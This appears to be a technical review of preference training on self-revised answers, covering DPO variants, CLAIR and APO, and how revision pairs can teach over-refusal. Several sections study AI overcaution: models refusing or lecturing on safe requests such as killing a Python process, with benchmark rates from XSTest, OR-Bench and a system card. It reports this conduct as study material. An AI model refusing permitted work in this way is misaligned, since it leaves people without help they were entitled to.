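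These results weaken the case against small edits but do not settle it. Most answers in UltraFeedback were written independently, so even its closest pairs probably differ more than a draft differs from the same draft with one word corrected.

### When training on refusals reduced refusal

Razin and colleagues' main experiment shows that displacement can undo safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in a training set taken from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal counted as the preferred answer. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

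After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training the model to prefer one refusal over another moved probability towards compliance. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

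The best remedy Razin and colleagues found was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

Self-revision can easily produce pairs in which both answers are refusals, such as when a cautious model drafts a refusal and then rewrites it more politely. Even if the polite version is better and the automatic label is therefore correct, DPO could still make the model more willing to comply. A judge that only checks which answer is better wouldn't catch this.

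### Losses that protect the chosen answer

Pal and colleagues' solution, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Writing $r(y)=\beta\log\rho(y)$ for the implicit reward, the loss as Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give it is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)-\lambda\max(0,-r(y_w))\big).$$

When $r(y_w)$ is positive, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. When $r(y_w)$ is negative, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $(1+\lambda)\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)$. With $\lambda=2.5$, each unit that the chosen answer loses counts 3.5 times as much as a unit that the rejected answer loses. The contributions from the opening words that both answers share also no longer cancel, so the net effect of the loss is to push the probability of those words up.

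Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) tried DPO and several other methods for a Polish language model before adopting DPO-Positive, with $\beta=0.05$ and $\lambda=2.5$, as described in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*. They write the penalty outside the factor $\beta$, which would make it 20 times stronger at these settings than in Cho and colleagues' version, so anyone copying the numbers should check the formula too. They had also removed pairs whose quality scores differed by less than two points out of ten, so their results are little evidence of how the method handles pairs with only a slight improvement.

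Cho and colleagues argue that DPO-Positive does not solve the basic problem, because its loss can still approach its minimum if the rejected answer's probability goes to zero and the chosen answer's does not. They also examine the common alternative, which adds the fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer to DPO. With $\beta=0.1$ and equal weight on both losses, the fine-tuning term pushes up the chosen answer's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. Training this way on revision pairs would be close to imitating the revisions.

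Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. The mixture can't fall to zero, so lowering the rejected answer's probability eventually does little to reduce the loss. For a single pair, the chosen answer provably keeps at least a fixed fraction of its reference probability if the loss falls at every step.

Several papers from 2026 examine other possible causes of displacement in the method. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to the lack of normalisation in DPO's implicit reward, so DPO doesn't properly account for answers outside the pair. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers the penalty for drifting from the reference model, written as a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The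 paper proves that the penalty can resist displacement only if $f$ has its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more, but it doesn't prove that this condition is sufficient. The usual Kullback-Leibler penalty, $f(t)=t\log t$, doesn't meet the condition because its minimum is at about 0.37.

For small edits, it makes sense to change the weight of individual tokens. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that talks with autistic children in therapy sessions, where agreeing with a child's wrong answer can do harm. If the model's reply gave in to the child, GPT-4.1 corrected it with as few changes as possible, and the correction became the chosen answer. If the reply was already sound, it stayed as the chosen answer and GPT-4.1 wrote a worse version. The rewrite was therefore preferred only when the original reply gave in to the child, whereas automatic labelling always marks the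 rewrite as preferred.

The loss gives extra weight to the changed tokens in the rejected answer and less to the tokens both answers share. The table shows the proportion of replies that GPT-4.1 judged not to have given in.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | Then DPO | Then TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Chinese-8B | 61.0% | 78.6% | 88.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 63.7% | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 86.8% | 92.3% |

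Plain DPO helped considerably despite the small edits. But it shifted the probabilities of shared tokens and of the token that ends a reply, and both shifts were associated with repetition and overlong replies. The replies were only about 13 to 17 characters long, so these results may not apply to full-length answers.

Fodeh and colleagues used even closer pairs. Their models extracted structured records from text, and the rejected record often differed from the correct one by a single label. On a dataset of clinical communication, DPO changed six models' main scores by between −5.1 and +3.4 points. DPO-Positive did better than DPO on all six, but by less than 0.25 points on five of them. IPO did badly on all six and cut one model's score from 79.1 to 12.8, so its finite target for the gap does not prevent poor results by itself. Fodeh and colleagues' method adds a fine-tuning term only for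 tokens in the chosen record whose probability is below a threshold. It improved all six models by 1.3 to 6.6 points.

Matching words isn't always enough to decide which tokens to protect. In an example from Dutulescu and colleagues, a wrong number in the rejected answer also appears in the chosen answer, where it is correct. Their method instead compares each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen answer and the average gradient of all chosen answers, then reduces the penalty on tokens where these agree. This raised the average over 11 benchmarks by 0.97 points compared with DPO. As $\beta$ decreased, standard DPO got sharply worse while their method kept improving. DPO's decline at low $\beta$ may be one reason the high $\beta$ of 0.5 in Direct Principle Feedback worked well with revision pairs.

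### CLAIR and Anchored Preference Optimization

The most detailed experiment on revision pairs combines a way of making data with a new family of losses. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and used each to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

- **CLAIR:** Llama writes the draft, and GPT-4-turbo revises it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging, with as few changes as possible. The revision is always chosen.
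- **On-policy judge:** Llama writes two answers, and GPT-4-turbo picks the better one.
- **Off-policy judge:** Other models write the two answers, and a judge picks the better one.
- **Stronger Preferred:** Llama and GPT-4-turbo answer separately, and GPT-4-turbo's answer is always chosen.

CLAIR and Stronger Preferred both use automatic labels and take every chosen answer from GPT-4-turbo. The main difference is that GPT-4-turbo revises Llama's draft in CLAIR but writes its own answer in Stronger Preferred, so comparing them isolates the effect of revising.

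D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also proposed Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), which specifies whether each answer should become more or less likely. They tested two versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r(y_w))+\sigma(r(y_l)),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r(y_w))-\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l)).$$

APO-zero makes the model more likely to produce the chosen answer and less likely to produce the rejected one. It suits data in which the chosen answers are better than the model's usual ones. APO-down makes both answers less likely, the rejected one more so, and suits a model whose usual answers are already better than the chosen ones.

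At the start of training, both rewards are zero, and APO-zero moves the model in exactly the same direction as DPO. They differ later because APO-zero pushes on each answer with strength $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, where $r$ is that answer's reward. This strength is greatest at $r=0$ and fades as $r$ moves away from zero. If displacement has begun and the chosen answer's reward is −0.5 while the rejected answer's is −3, APO-zero pushes the chosen answer up about five times as hard as it pushes the rejected answer down, whereas DPO would still push both equally.

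The training curves fit this account. On held-out pairs, the rewards under DPO first followed those under APO-zero and then fell, like those under APO-down.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained each model for 18 passes through the data and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the best gain in percentage points on the June and August 2024 versions of the test. Llama started at 41.45% on the June version, 17 points behind GPT-4-turbo.

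| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Fine-tuning on chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 | 0.65 / 2.70 |
| On-policy judge | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 0.65 / 4.20 |
| Off-policy judge | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −1.95 / 2.85 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 |

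Revision pairs with APO-zero gave the largest gain on both the June and August versions of the test. With plain DPO, revision pairs were much worse than on-policy judged pairs in June (0.55 against 4.00) and about equal in August (5.05 against 5.20). A developer who used only DPO and the June test would have concluded that revision pairs were nearly useless.

The figures are from the best of 18 checkpoints, which inflates every method's results. Averaged over all checkpoints, APO-zero on CLAIR gained 2.93 points in June and 4.39 in August. Both were still the highest averages in the experiment.

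Revision pairs do less well on other measurements. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, training with APO-zero raised the score by 5.08 points with CLAIR's revision pairs and by 5.51 with on-policy judged pairs. The largest gain, 7.63 points, came from judged pairs with APO-down. DPO lengthened the average answer by 966 characters with CLAIR and by 341 with on-policy judged pairs. With APO-zero, the increases were much closer, at 520 and 484.

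The Stronger Preferred results show how harmful an automatic label can be when the answers are unrelated. Imitating GPT-4-turbo's answers helped Llama, but learning to prefer them over its own answers with DPO lowered its performance by up to 5 points. GPT-4-turbo's answers were good enough to learn from, so the harm came from contrasting them with Llama's own.

### Small targeted edits against larger changes

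Small edits may help because they leave fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn. Huang and Goyal tested a version of this idea in *DCRM* by dividing the gain in quality between two answers, as scored by a reward model, by the distance between them. The distance combines edit distance with the difference in the answers' log-probabilities. Across their datasets, the average ratio correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the quality gain alone and −0.51 for edit distance alone. A small distance is therefore useful mainly when the improvement is large relative to it, and a revision that improves nothing scores zero at any distance.

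Huang and Goyal also compared automatic and judged labels on identical pairs, though not revision pairs. Each pair had one answer from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B. A reward model scored Gemma's answer higher about 70% of the time. Training on the reward model's labels raised Llama-3.2-1B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.2% to 20.0%, while automatically labelling Gemma's answer as preferred lowered it to 10.3%. The difference was smaller for Llama-2-7B, which reached 14.1% with the reward model's labels and 13.3% with the automatic ones. Automatic labels gave the better result on only one measure, Llama-3.2-1B's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

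Human edits can be hard for a model to learn from. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) treats professional corrections of machine translations as preferred over the originals, so the labels are automatic even though the revisers are human. After training with IPO or a related loss on English-to-German translation, the model ranked the corrected version higher in at most 68% of test pairs.

The argument against small edits is that they weaken the signal and risk displacement. The evidence supports this for plain DPO, but not uniformly. Lai and colleagues saw large gains from plain DPO, while Fodeh and colleagues' results ranged from a clear loss to a moderate gain. Changing the loss or the token weights helped in both cases. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them in training and did better than both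 DPO-Positive and DPO with an added fine-tuning term.

CLAIR is weaker evidence about small edits than its name suggests. GPT-4-turbo's "minimal" revisions differed from the drafts by 1,108 characters on average, only 12% less than two answers that Llama wrote separately differed from each other. Token overlap was 43% for the CLAIR pairs and 39% for the separately written (on-policy) pairs. The experiment is therefore better evidence about substantial rewrites that follow the original's outline than about changes to a few words.

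CLAIR's gains also depended on a reviser far better than the model being trained, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test Llama as its own reviser. The reviser's ability affects which loss to use, because APO-zero suits revisions that are better than the model's usual answers. GPT-4-turbo could mostly provide such revisions, but a model revising its own good drafts may not. A loss that reliably makes every revision more likely will also make the bad ones more likely.

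## How revision pairs can teach over-refusal

*Over-refusal* means declining or lecturing in reply to a safe request. For example, a user who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program, but a model might refuse or open with a warning about violence. Revision pairs could teach this habit because rewriting an answer to remove harmful content can also remove useful information, and the automatic label marks the rewrite as better either way.

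### What counts as over-refusal

The same words can be a justified refusal of one request and an over-refusal of another. The table gives invented replies to three requests about killing.

| Request | Reply | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | "Find its ID with `pgrep python`, then run `kill` followed by the ID." | Full answer |
| How do I kill a Python process? | "I can't help with killing or harming anyone." | Over-refusal |
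| How do I kill a Python process? | "Violence is never acceptable. To stop the program, run `kill`." | Over-refusal by lecturing |
| How do I kill a person? | "I won't help with that, because it would cost someone their life." | Justified refusal |
| How do I kill a person? | "I can't answer that." | Justified refusal, but evasive |
| How do I kill the security software on my work laptop? | "It usually restarts itself, and disabling it may break your employer's rules. IT can pause it if it blocks your work." | Safe partial answer |

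*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as refusing when a safe and plausible answer was possible. The definition includes borderline cases, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

Evasion is a separate fault from over-refusal. Bai and colleagues use the word for canned replies that shut down a discussion without giving a reason. A model that explains at length why it will not stop a Python process is over-refusing without being evasive.

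### The argument and its premises

The argument that revision pairs teach over-refusal has four premises:

1. The prompts come from red-teaming.
2. The principles call only for less harm.
3. The revisions therefore mostly remove help.
4. The automatic label never marks a more helpful draft as better.

If all four are true, the model learns to prefer the less helpful answer to a red-team prompt. This preference is often right for such prompts, and it becomes over-refusal only if the model also applies it to safe requests. The argument therefore depends on a further assumption that the preference generalises in this way.

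The premise about prompts holds for the original Constitutional AI and Hugging Face's recipe, but not for every recipe. In Direct Principle Feedback, the conversations were about ordinary subjects such as sports brands, and a good revision was still helpful while avoiding the forbidden topic. Red-team data can also contain safe requests, such as the question about effective bank robbers in Zhang's replication, where the revision added a lecture on the seriousness of crime.

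The original principles fit the second premise closely. Of the 16 revision instructions that Bai and colleagues wrote, 14 tell the model to remove, avoid or reduce something objectionable. The other two call for an answer suitable for children and for one that a caring friend or therapist might give. None of the instructions mentions helpfulness or tells the model to answer the question. Two of the 16 tell the model to address the user's harmful or problematic assumptions, which encourages it to lecture them.

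Their 16 principles for comparing answers are more balanced than the revision instructions. Three mention helpfulness, and three warn against answers that are preachy, accusatory, condescending or similar. A developer who copies the revision instructions but replaces the judge with an automatic label therefore leaves out the only principles that discouraged lecturing.

The wording of the critique requests adds to the problem. One calls for the strongest argument that the model's last response was harmful in some way. If the draft correctly explained how to kill a Python process, a compliant model might write that the command could shut down someone else's program, then revise the answer to "Stopping programs can cause data loss, so please consult an administrator." The automatic label would mark this revision as the better answer.

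The fourth premise follows from the definition of an automatic label.

### What revisions removed in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues found that average helpfulness scores fell across successive revisions, which is the best direct evidence that revisions remove help. All of the prompts came from red-teaming, so the fall does not show how much of the lost help was safe to give.

One published series of revisions contains both useful and needless changes. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the draft gives practical tips. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks and assistance programmes. The next critique calls this answer perfect, but the model still rewrites it slightly. The third critique says the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does, and should discourage the crime more strongly. The model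 adds "Please do not commit a crime." The fourth revision drops the point about illegality and adds advice to always act ethically and respectfully.

Only the first revision removed harmful content, replacing it with a different kind of help. The later revisions still suggested food banks and mostly adjusted the moralising. A pair made from the draft and the fourth revision would teach the model to prefer all of these changes together.

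Bai and colleagues also report that the revised responses were "rarely evasive". They had set out to fix the evasiveness of their previous assistant, which they had trained on human labels. When asked about the best career path for a woman, that assistant replied, "Sorry, I'm unable to provide responses to this." The labels had probably encouraged such over-refusals, because crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmless response and a canned refusal is completely harmless. Judged labels can therefore teach over-refusal too if the judge considers only harm.

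The final Constitutional AI model answered the career question, and Bai and colleagues call it "virtually never evasive", but it could still lecture. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", it told the user to learn about the harms of racism and suggested therapy if they struggled with these issues. Like the over-trained models that became overly harsh, this model was trained on judged comparisons, so its lecturing is evidence about safety training in general, not about revision pairs.

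The model fine-tuned only on revisions and ordinary helpful answers is more relevant to the question. Crowdworkers found it less helpful than either assistant trained with human feedback. However, both of those assistants had also gone through reinforcement learning and this model had not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the revisions.

### From harmful requests to safe ones

A small model shows how a preference for declining could spread from harmful requests to safe ones. Let $D$ be 1 if an answer declines and 0 if it helps, and let $H$ be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is safe. Suppose the reward is

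$$w_D\,D + w_{DH}\,D H.$$

Declining a safe request then scores $w_D$, and declining a harmful one scores $w_D + w_{DH}$. Training should produce a negative $w_D$ and a larger positive $w_{DH}$.

Now suppose that every request in the training data is harmful, every draft helps and every revision declines. The two features always appear together, so each pair raises both weights by the same amount, and if they start at zero, they stay equal. When declining leads by 4 on harmful requests, which gives it a 98% chance of winning, it also leads by 2 on safe ones, which gives it an 88% chance. The data contained no safe requests, so nothing in it taught the model to treat them differently.

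Adding safe requests changes this. If they make up a share $q$ of the pairs, and in each of them a helpful answer is chosen over a refusal, the first push on $w_D$ is

$$\tfrac12(1-q)-\tfrac12 q=\tfrac12-q.$$

With one safe pair in ten, the push is still towards declining safe requests, at 0.4. It reverses only when declining has roughly a 90% chance of winning on harmful requests. With equal numbers of safe and harmful pairs, the push starts at zero and then becomes negative. A few safe pairs can therefore correct the mistake eventually, but the model may over-refuse if training stops early.

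A language model can usually recognise many harmful requests before preference training begins, so refusal probably spreads to safe requests less than in this example. Training on refusals with DPO can even lower refusal rates, as it did in experiments by Razin and colleagues. But a revision that needlessly declines a safe request is worse than the example assumes, because it directly teaches the model to decline them.

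Bai and colleagues also trained on examples of ordinary help, which made up about 27% of the fine-tuning examples if they used all four revisions for each prompt, or 60% if they used only the last. In the judged stage, about 43% of the comparisons concerned helpfulness. We therefore cannot tell from their results what would happen to a model trained only on revised answers to red-team prompts.

### Why harmful prompts cannot reveal over-refusal

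Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest* that a model that refuses every prompt would be perfectly harmless but completely useless. On a test of 100 harmful requests, it would score 100%, the same as an ideal model that refuses those requests but still answers safe questions such as how to kill a Python process.

Hugging Face's ten red-team prompts and the harmful requests in Zhang's replication both have this limitation. The 9.8% drop in MT-Bench score that Zhang found is a warning sign, but a general test of helpfulness cannot distinguish needless refusals from other faults, such as endless farewells. To measure over-refusal, a developer needs safe requests that a cautious model is likely to misread as harmful.

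### Benchmarks built from safe requests

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 prompts of each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. They also made 200 unsafe prompts by slightly changing the safe ones, for example from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The unsafe prompts show whether a model avoids over-refusal by complying with everything.

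The researchers read each reply and classed it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which mixes the two. A reply that only suggested alternatives counted as a full refusal. They found these rates on the safe prompts:

| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
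| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Without a safety prompt, Mistral had low refusal rates, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 refused even to say where to buy a can of coke. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to *lexical overfitting*, excessive sensitivity to particular words.

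By 2024 XSTest had become too easy for the best models, so Cui and colleagues automated prompt writing for OR-Bench. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each into five versions meant to be safe but likely to trigger refusals. Three other models voted on whether each version was safe. OR-Bench has 80,000 of these rewritten prompts, plus about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused and 600 harmful ones for comparison.

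Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard prompts and 73% of the full set. On the hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8% and GPT-4o refused 6.7%. Cui and colleagues also cite a 2023 Hacker News thread about Claude 2.1's refusal to kill a Python process.

The hard set probably exaggerates over-refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. Selecting prompts that several models refuse would tend to pick out the harmful ones, so some of the refusals may have been justified.

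Newer benchmarks add context to the prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) marks the words that trigger refusals, such as "kill", and tests whole conversations as well as single questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) studies models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, and finds that harmful text in the documents can trigger a refusal even when the question is benign. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a process because a retrieved page contains harmful text that the user never saw.

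None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of revision pairs. The models had gone through many kinds of training, and stronger safety training of any kind can raise refusals of safe requests, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains with the example of a Python process. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares training methods for models that reason before they answer. One existing method, R2D, made models refuse many harmful requests but often greatly increased refusals of benign ones. Another, SafeChain, reduced benign refusals but gave little protection.

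### Over-refusal in current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for benign and harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested the models through its API without a system prompt, and on Claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

| Model | Harmless replies, API | Harmless replies, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
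|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The trade-off between harmlessness and over-refusal is now small but has not disappeared. The safety instructions raised both the harmless rate and the over-refusal rate for every model. On the API, Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless rate and the lowest over-refusal rate. A model can still improve on one measure without getting worse on the other, since Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on both.

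Rates this close to zero also suggest that the benign requests have become too easy to reveal differences between the best models. Harder or more specialised tests still reveal them. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

Some needless refusals come from separate classifiers rather than the trained model, so better preference pairs would not fix them. The tests in the table left out the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some benign uses. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks in its index went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all biology and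 cybersecurity questions.

### Putting help into the pairs

The simplest remedy in the data is to include safe requests that resemble harmful ones, with a full answer chosen over a refusal. In the small model above, these pairs distinguish the rule "decline harmful requests" from the rule "decline". Ordinary requests probably help less, because a model can learn to answer questions about cooking and still refuse safe requests that contain the word "kill".

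Running safe requests through the usual critique and revision would not produce these pairs, because the principles lead the reviser to find harm. The reviser needs a principle such as "answer safe requests fully and do not lecture", and permission to leave a good draft alone. Revision can then also correct over-refusal. If the draft says "I can't help with killing" and the revision gives the command to kill the process, the automatic label is right and the pair teaches the model to help.

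The original method produced few corrections of needless refusals, since a model trained only to be helpful wrote the drafts and would rarely have refused. A cautious modern model would refuse needlessly more often, which would leave more to correct. But the same model would also revise the drafts, and if it didn't recognise a refusal as needless, it would only make the refusal more polite.

Who writes the refusals may also matter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two ways of making safety pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter model at the Chinese video company Bilibili. Both used a refusal as the chosen answer. People wrote the refusals for one version, and the model itself wrote them for the other, following a system prompt to refuse.

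Li and colleagues report that the human refusals inflated the model's refusal rate and caused *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of previously learned abilities, while the model's own refusals did neither. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The human refusals had high perplexity, so training had to change the model more to make them likely.

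An example from Li and colleagues suggests a further explanation. Asked how to create a computer virus, the human wrote only that they could not answer this question for now and invited another. The model wrote that it could not provide guidance for creating computer viruses. Unlike the model's refusal, the human's does not mention the subject, so it would fit any request, including one about a Python process. Li and colleagues give no refusal rates, so the size of the effect and its cause remain unclear.

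The comparison is encouraging for self-revision, in which the model also writes the chosen answer. But the model wrote these refusals without a draft or a critique in its context, and labelling them as preferred was appropriate because the requests were unsafe. Refusing a safe request is just as unhelpful when the refusal is in the model's own words.

### Rewarding safe help directly

OpenAI's *safe-completion* training replaces the choice between complying and refusing with the goal of giving as much help as safety allows. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a safe answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

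$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing or a useful alternative. The next table applies the formula to two of the earlier requests, with invented scores.

| Request | Reply | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a Python process | The command, with an explanation | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
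| Kill a Python process | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Kill the security software on a work laptop | Full instructions for disabling it | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill the security software on a work laptop | General explanation and referral to IT | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Kill the security software on a work laptop | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Revising the first reply into the second would lower the reward from 1.0 to 0.1, but automatic labelling would mark the second reply as an improvement.

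To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer than the refusal-trained one on *dual-use* requests, which could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, and similarly safe on benign and malicious ones. Among safe replies, those from the safe-completion version were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use requests, and scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale on malicious ones.

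Only the small gain on benign requests is direct evidence about over-refusal. The large gain on malicious requests partly reflects the scoring scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety information 2 and concrete alternatives 3. A model can gain a point or two on malicious requests by refusing more constructively.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies and 87% of the refusal-trained replies as safe. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%.

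The experiment used no revision pairs, so it is evidence about safety training in general. It shows that a model can become more helpful on sensitive requests without becoming less safe, if the training reward counts both. Later work in this direction includes *ALTSTEER* (2026), which keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers its reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. That would improve a justified refusal, but a user mistakenly refused the command to kill a Python process would still not get it.

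## How self-critique limits what the data can teach

In self-revision, the model mainly tries to fix the faults it identified in its own critique. If it misses a violation in the critique, that violation will usually remain in the revision, which will still be automatically labelled as preferred.

### Noticing, describing and repairing a violation

To produce a useful revision, the model has to notice that the draft breaks the principle, describe the violation correctly, and fix it without making the rest of the answer worse.

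Suppose the principle is "remove illegal advice", and a landlord asks how to get rid of a tenant who has stopped paying. The draft reads: "Send a written notice about the arrears. If they ignore it, change the locks while they are at work." In many places, locking a tenant out without a court order is illegal. The table shows one sound revision and three failures.

| Step that fails | Critique | Revision |
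|---|---|---|
| None | "Locking a tenant out without a court order is often illegal." | "Send a written notice about the arrears. If they ignore it, apply to a court for an eviction order." |
| Noticing | "The answer breaks no law, but it could show more sympathy." | "I'm sorry, that sounds stressful. Send a written notice about the arrears. If they ignore it, change the locks while they are at work." |
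| Describing | "A written demand for money could be illegal harassment." | "Talk to them about the arrears. If they ignore you, change the locks while they are at work." |
| Repairing | "Locking a tenant out without a court order is often illegal." | "Send a written notice about the arrears. If they ignore it, change the locks while they are at work, but be aware that this may be illegal." |

The automatic label marks all four revisions as preferred. When the model fails to notice the lockout, both answers contain it, so the pair mainly teaches the model to open with sympathy. When the model misdescribes the violation, the pair trains it to drop the written notice, which was the lawful part of the advice. When the model identifies the violation but fails to fix it, it learns to give illegal advice with a warning attached. A developer who read only the critiques would miss this last failure,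 because the critique is correct.

Studies of reasoning errors have tried to measure how well models find errors separately from how well they correct them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) concluded that finding the mistake was the main obstacle, since models could often correct one when told where it was. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models write their reasoning in separate steps, identify the first faulty step and restart from just before it. Corrections succeeded two to four times as often when the retained text was free of errors. Larger models located their errors more precisely.

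*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, presumably because a model that answers again sometimes gets the right answer by luck. A wrong description of an error can also be worse than none. When the models received their own guess about the error's location as a hint, Claude's correction rate fell to 12.8% and GPT-3.5's fell from 26.8% to 15.5%.

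### The ceiling argument

If no judge checks the pairs, the model's own ability to notice violations seems to set a ceiling on what the data can teach. The argument has three premises:

1. An automatic label adds nothing beyond the fact that one text is a revision of the other.
2. Anything the pair teaches about the principle must therefore come from differences between the two texts.
3. A reviser removes a violation reliably only if it notices it.

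If the model never notices a violation, its original and revised answers provide no useful contrast for learning to avoid it. Training can therefore teach the model to avoid in its first answer only the violations it would have caught on a second look.

The effect is easy to put in numbers. Let $v$ be the share of drafts that contain a certain violation. Let $n$ be the chance that the model notices it, $d$ the chance that it then describes it correctly, and $r$ the chance that it then repairs it. If revision never adds the violation and removes it only in this way, the first push of training against the violation is half the average difference between the two answers:

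$$\tfrac12\,v\,n\,d\,r.$$

If half of the drafts contain the violation and the model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, the push against the violation is about 0.13. That push is zero if $n$ is zero. A stock closing line that appears in every revision and no draft gets a push of 0.50.

Sometimes removing the violation by chance doesn't change this. Suppose a model never notices the violation and revises by answering again, and 30% of both its first and second answers contain the violation. Revision then removes the violation in 21% of pairs and introduces it in another 21%, so the two groups cancel out. The automatic label prefers the clean answer in only half of these pairs, while a judge who could recognise the violation would prefer it in all of them. A judge who misses the same violation as the reviser would do no better than the automatic label.

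A model may still generalise beyond what its critiques catch. If it learns from many pairs to avoid obvious scams, it may also avoid some subtle ones that its critiques would have missed, though the data does not guarantee this.

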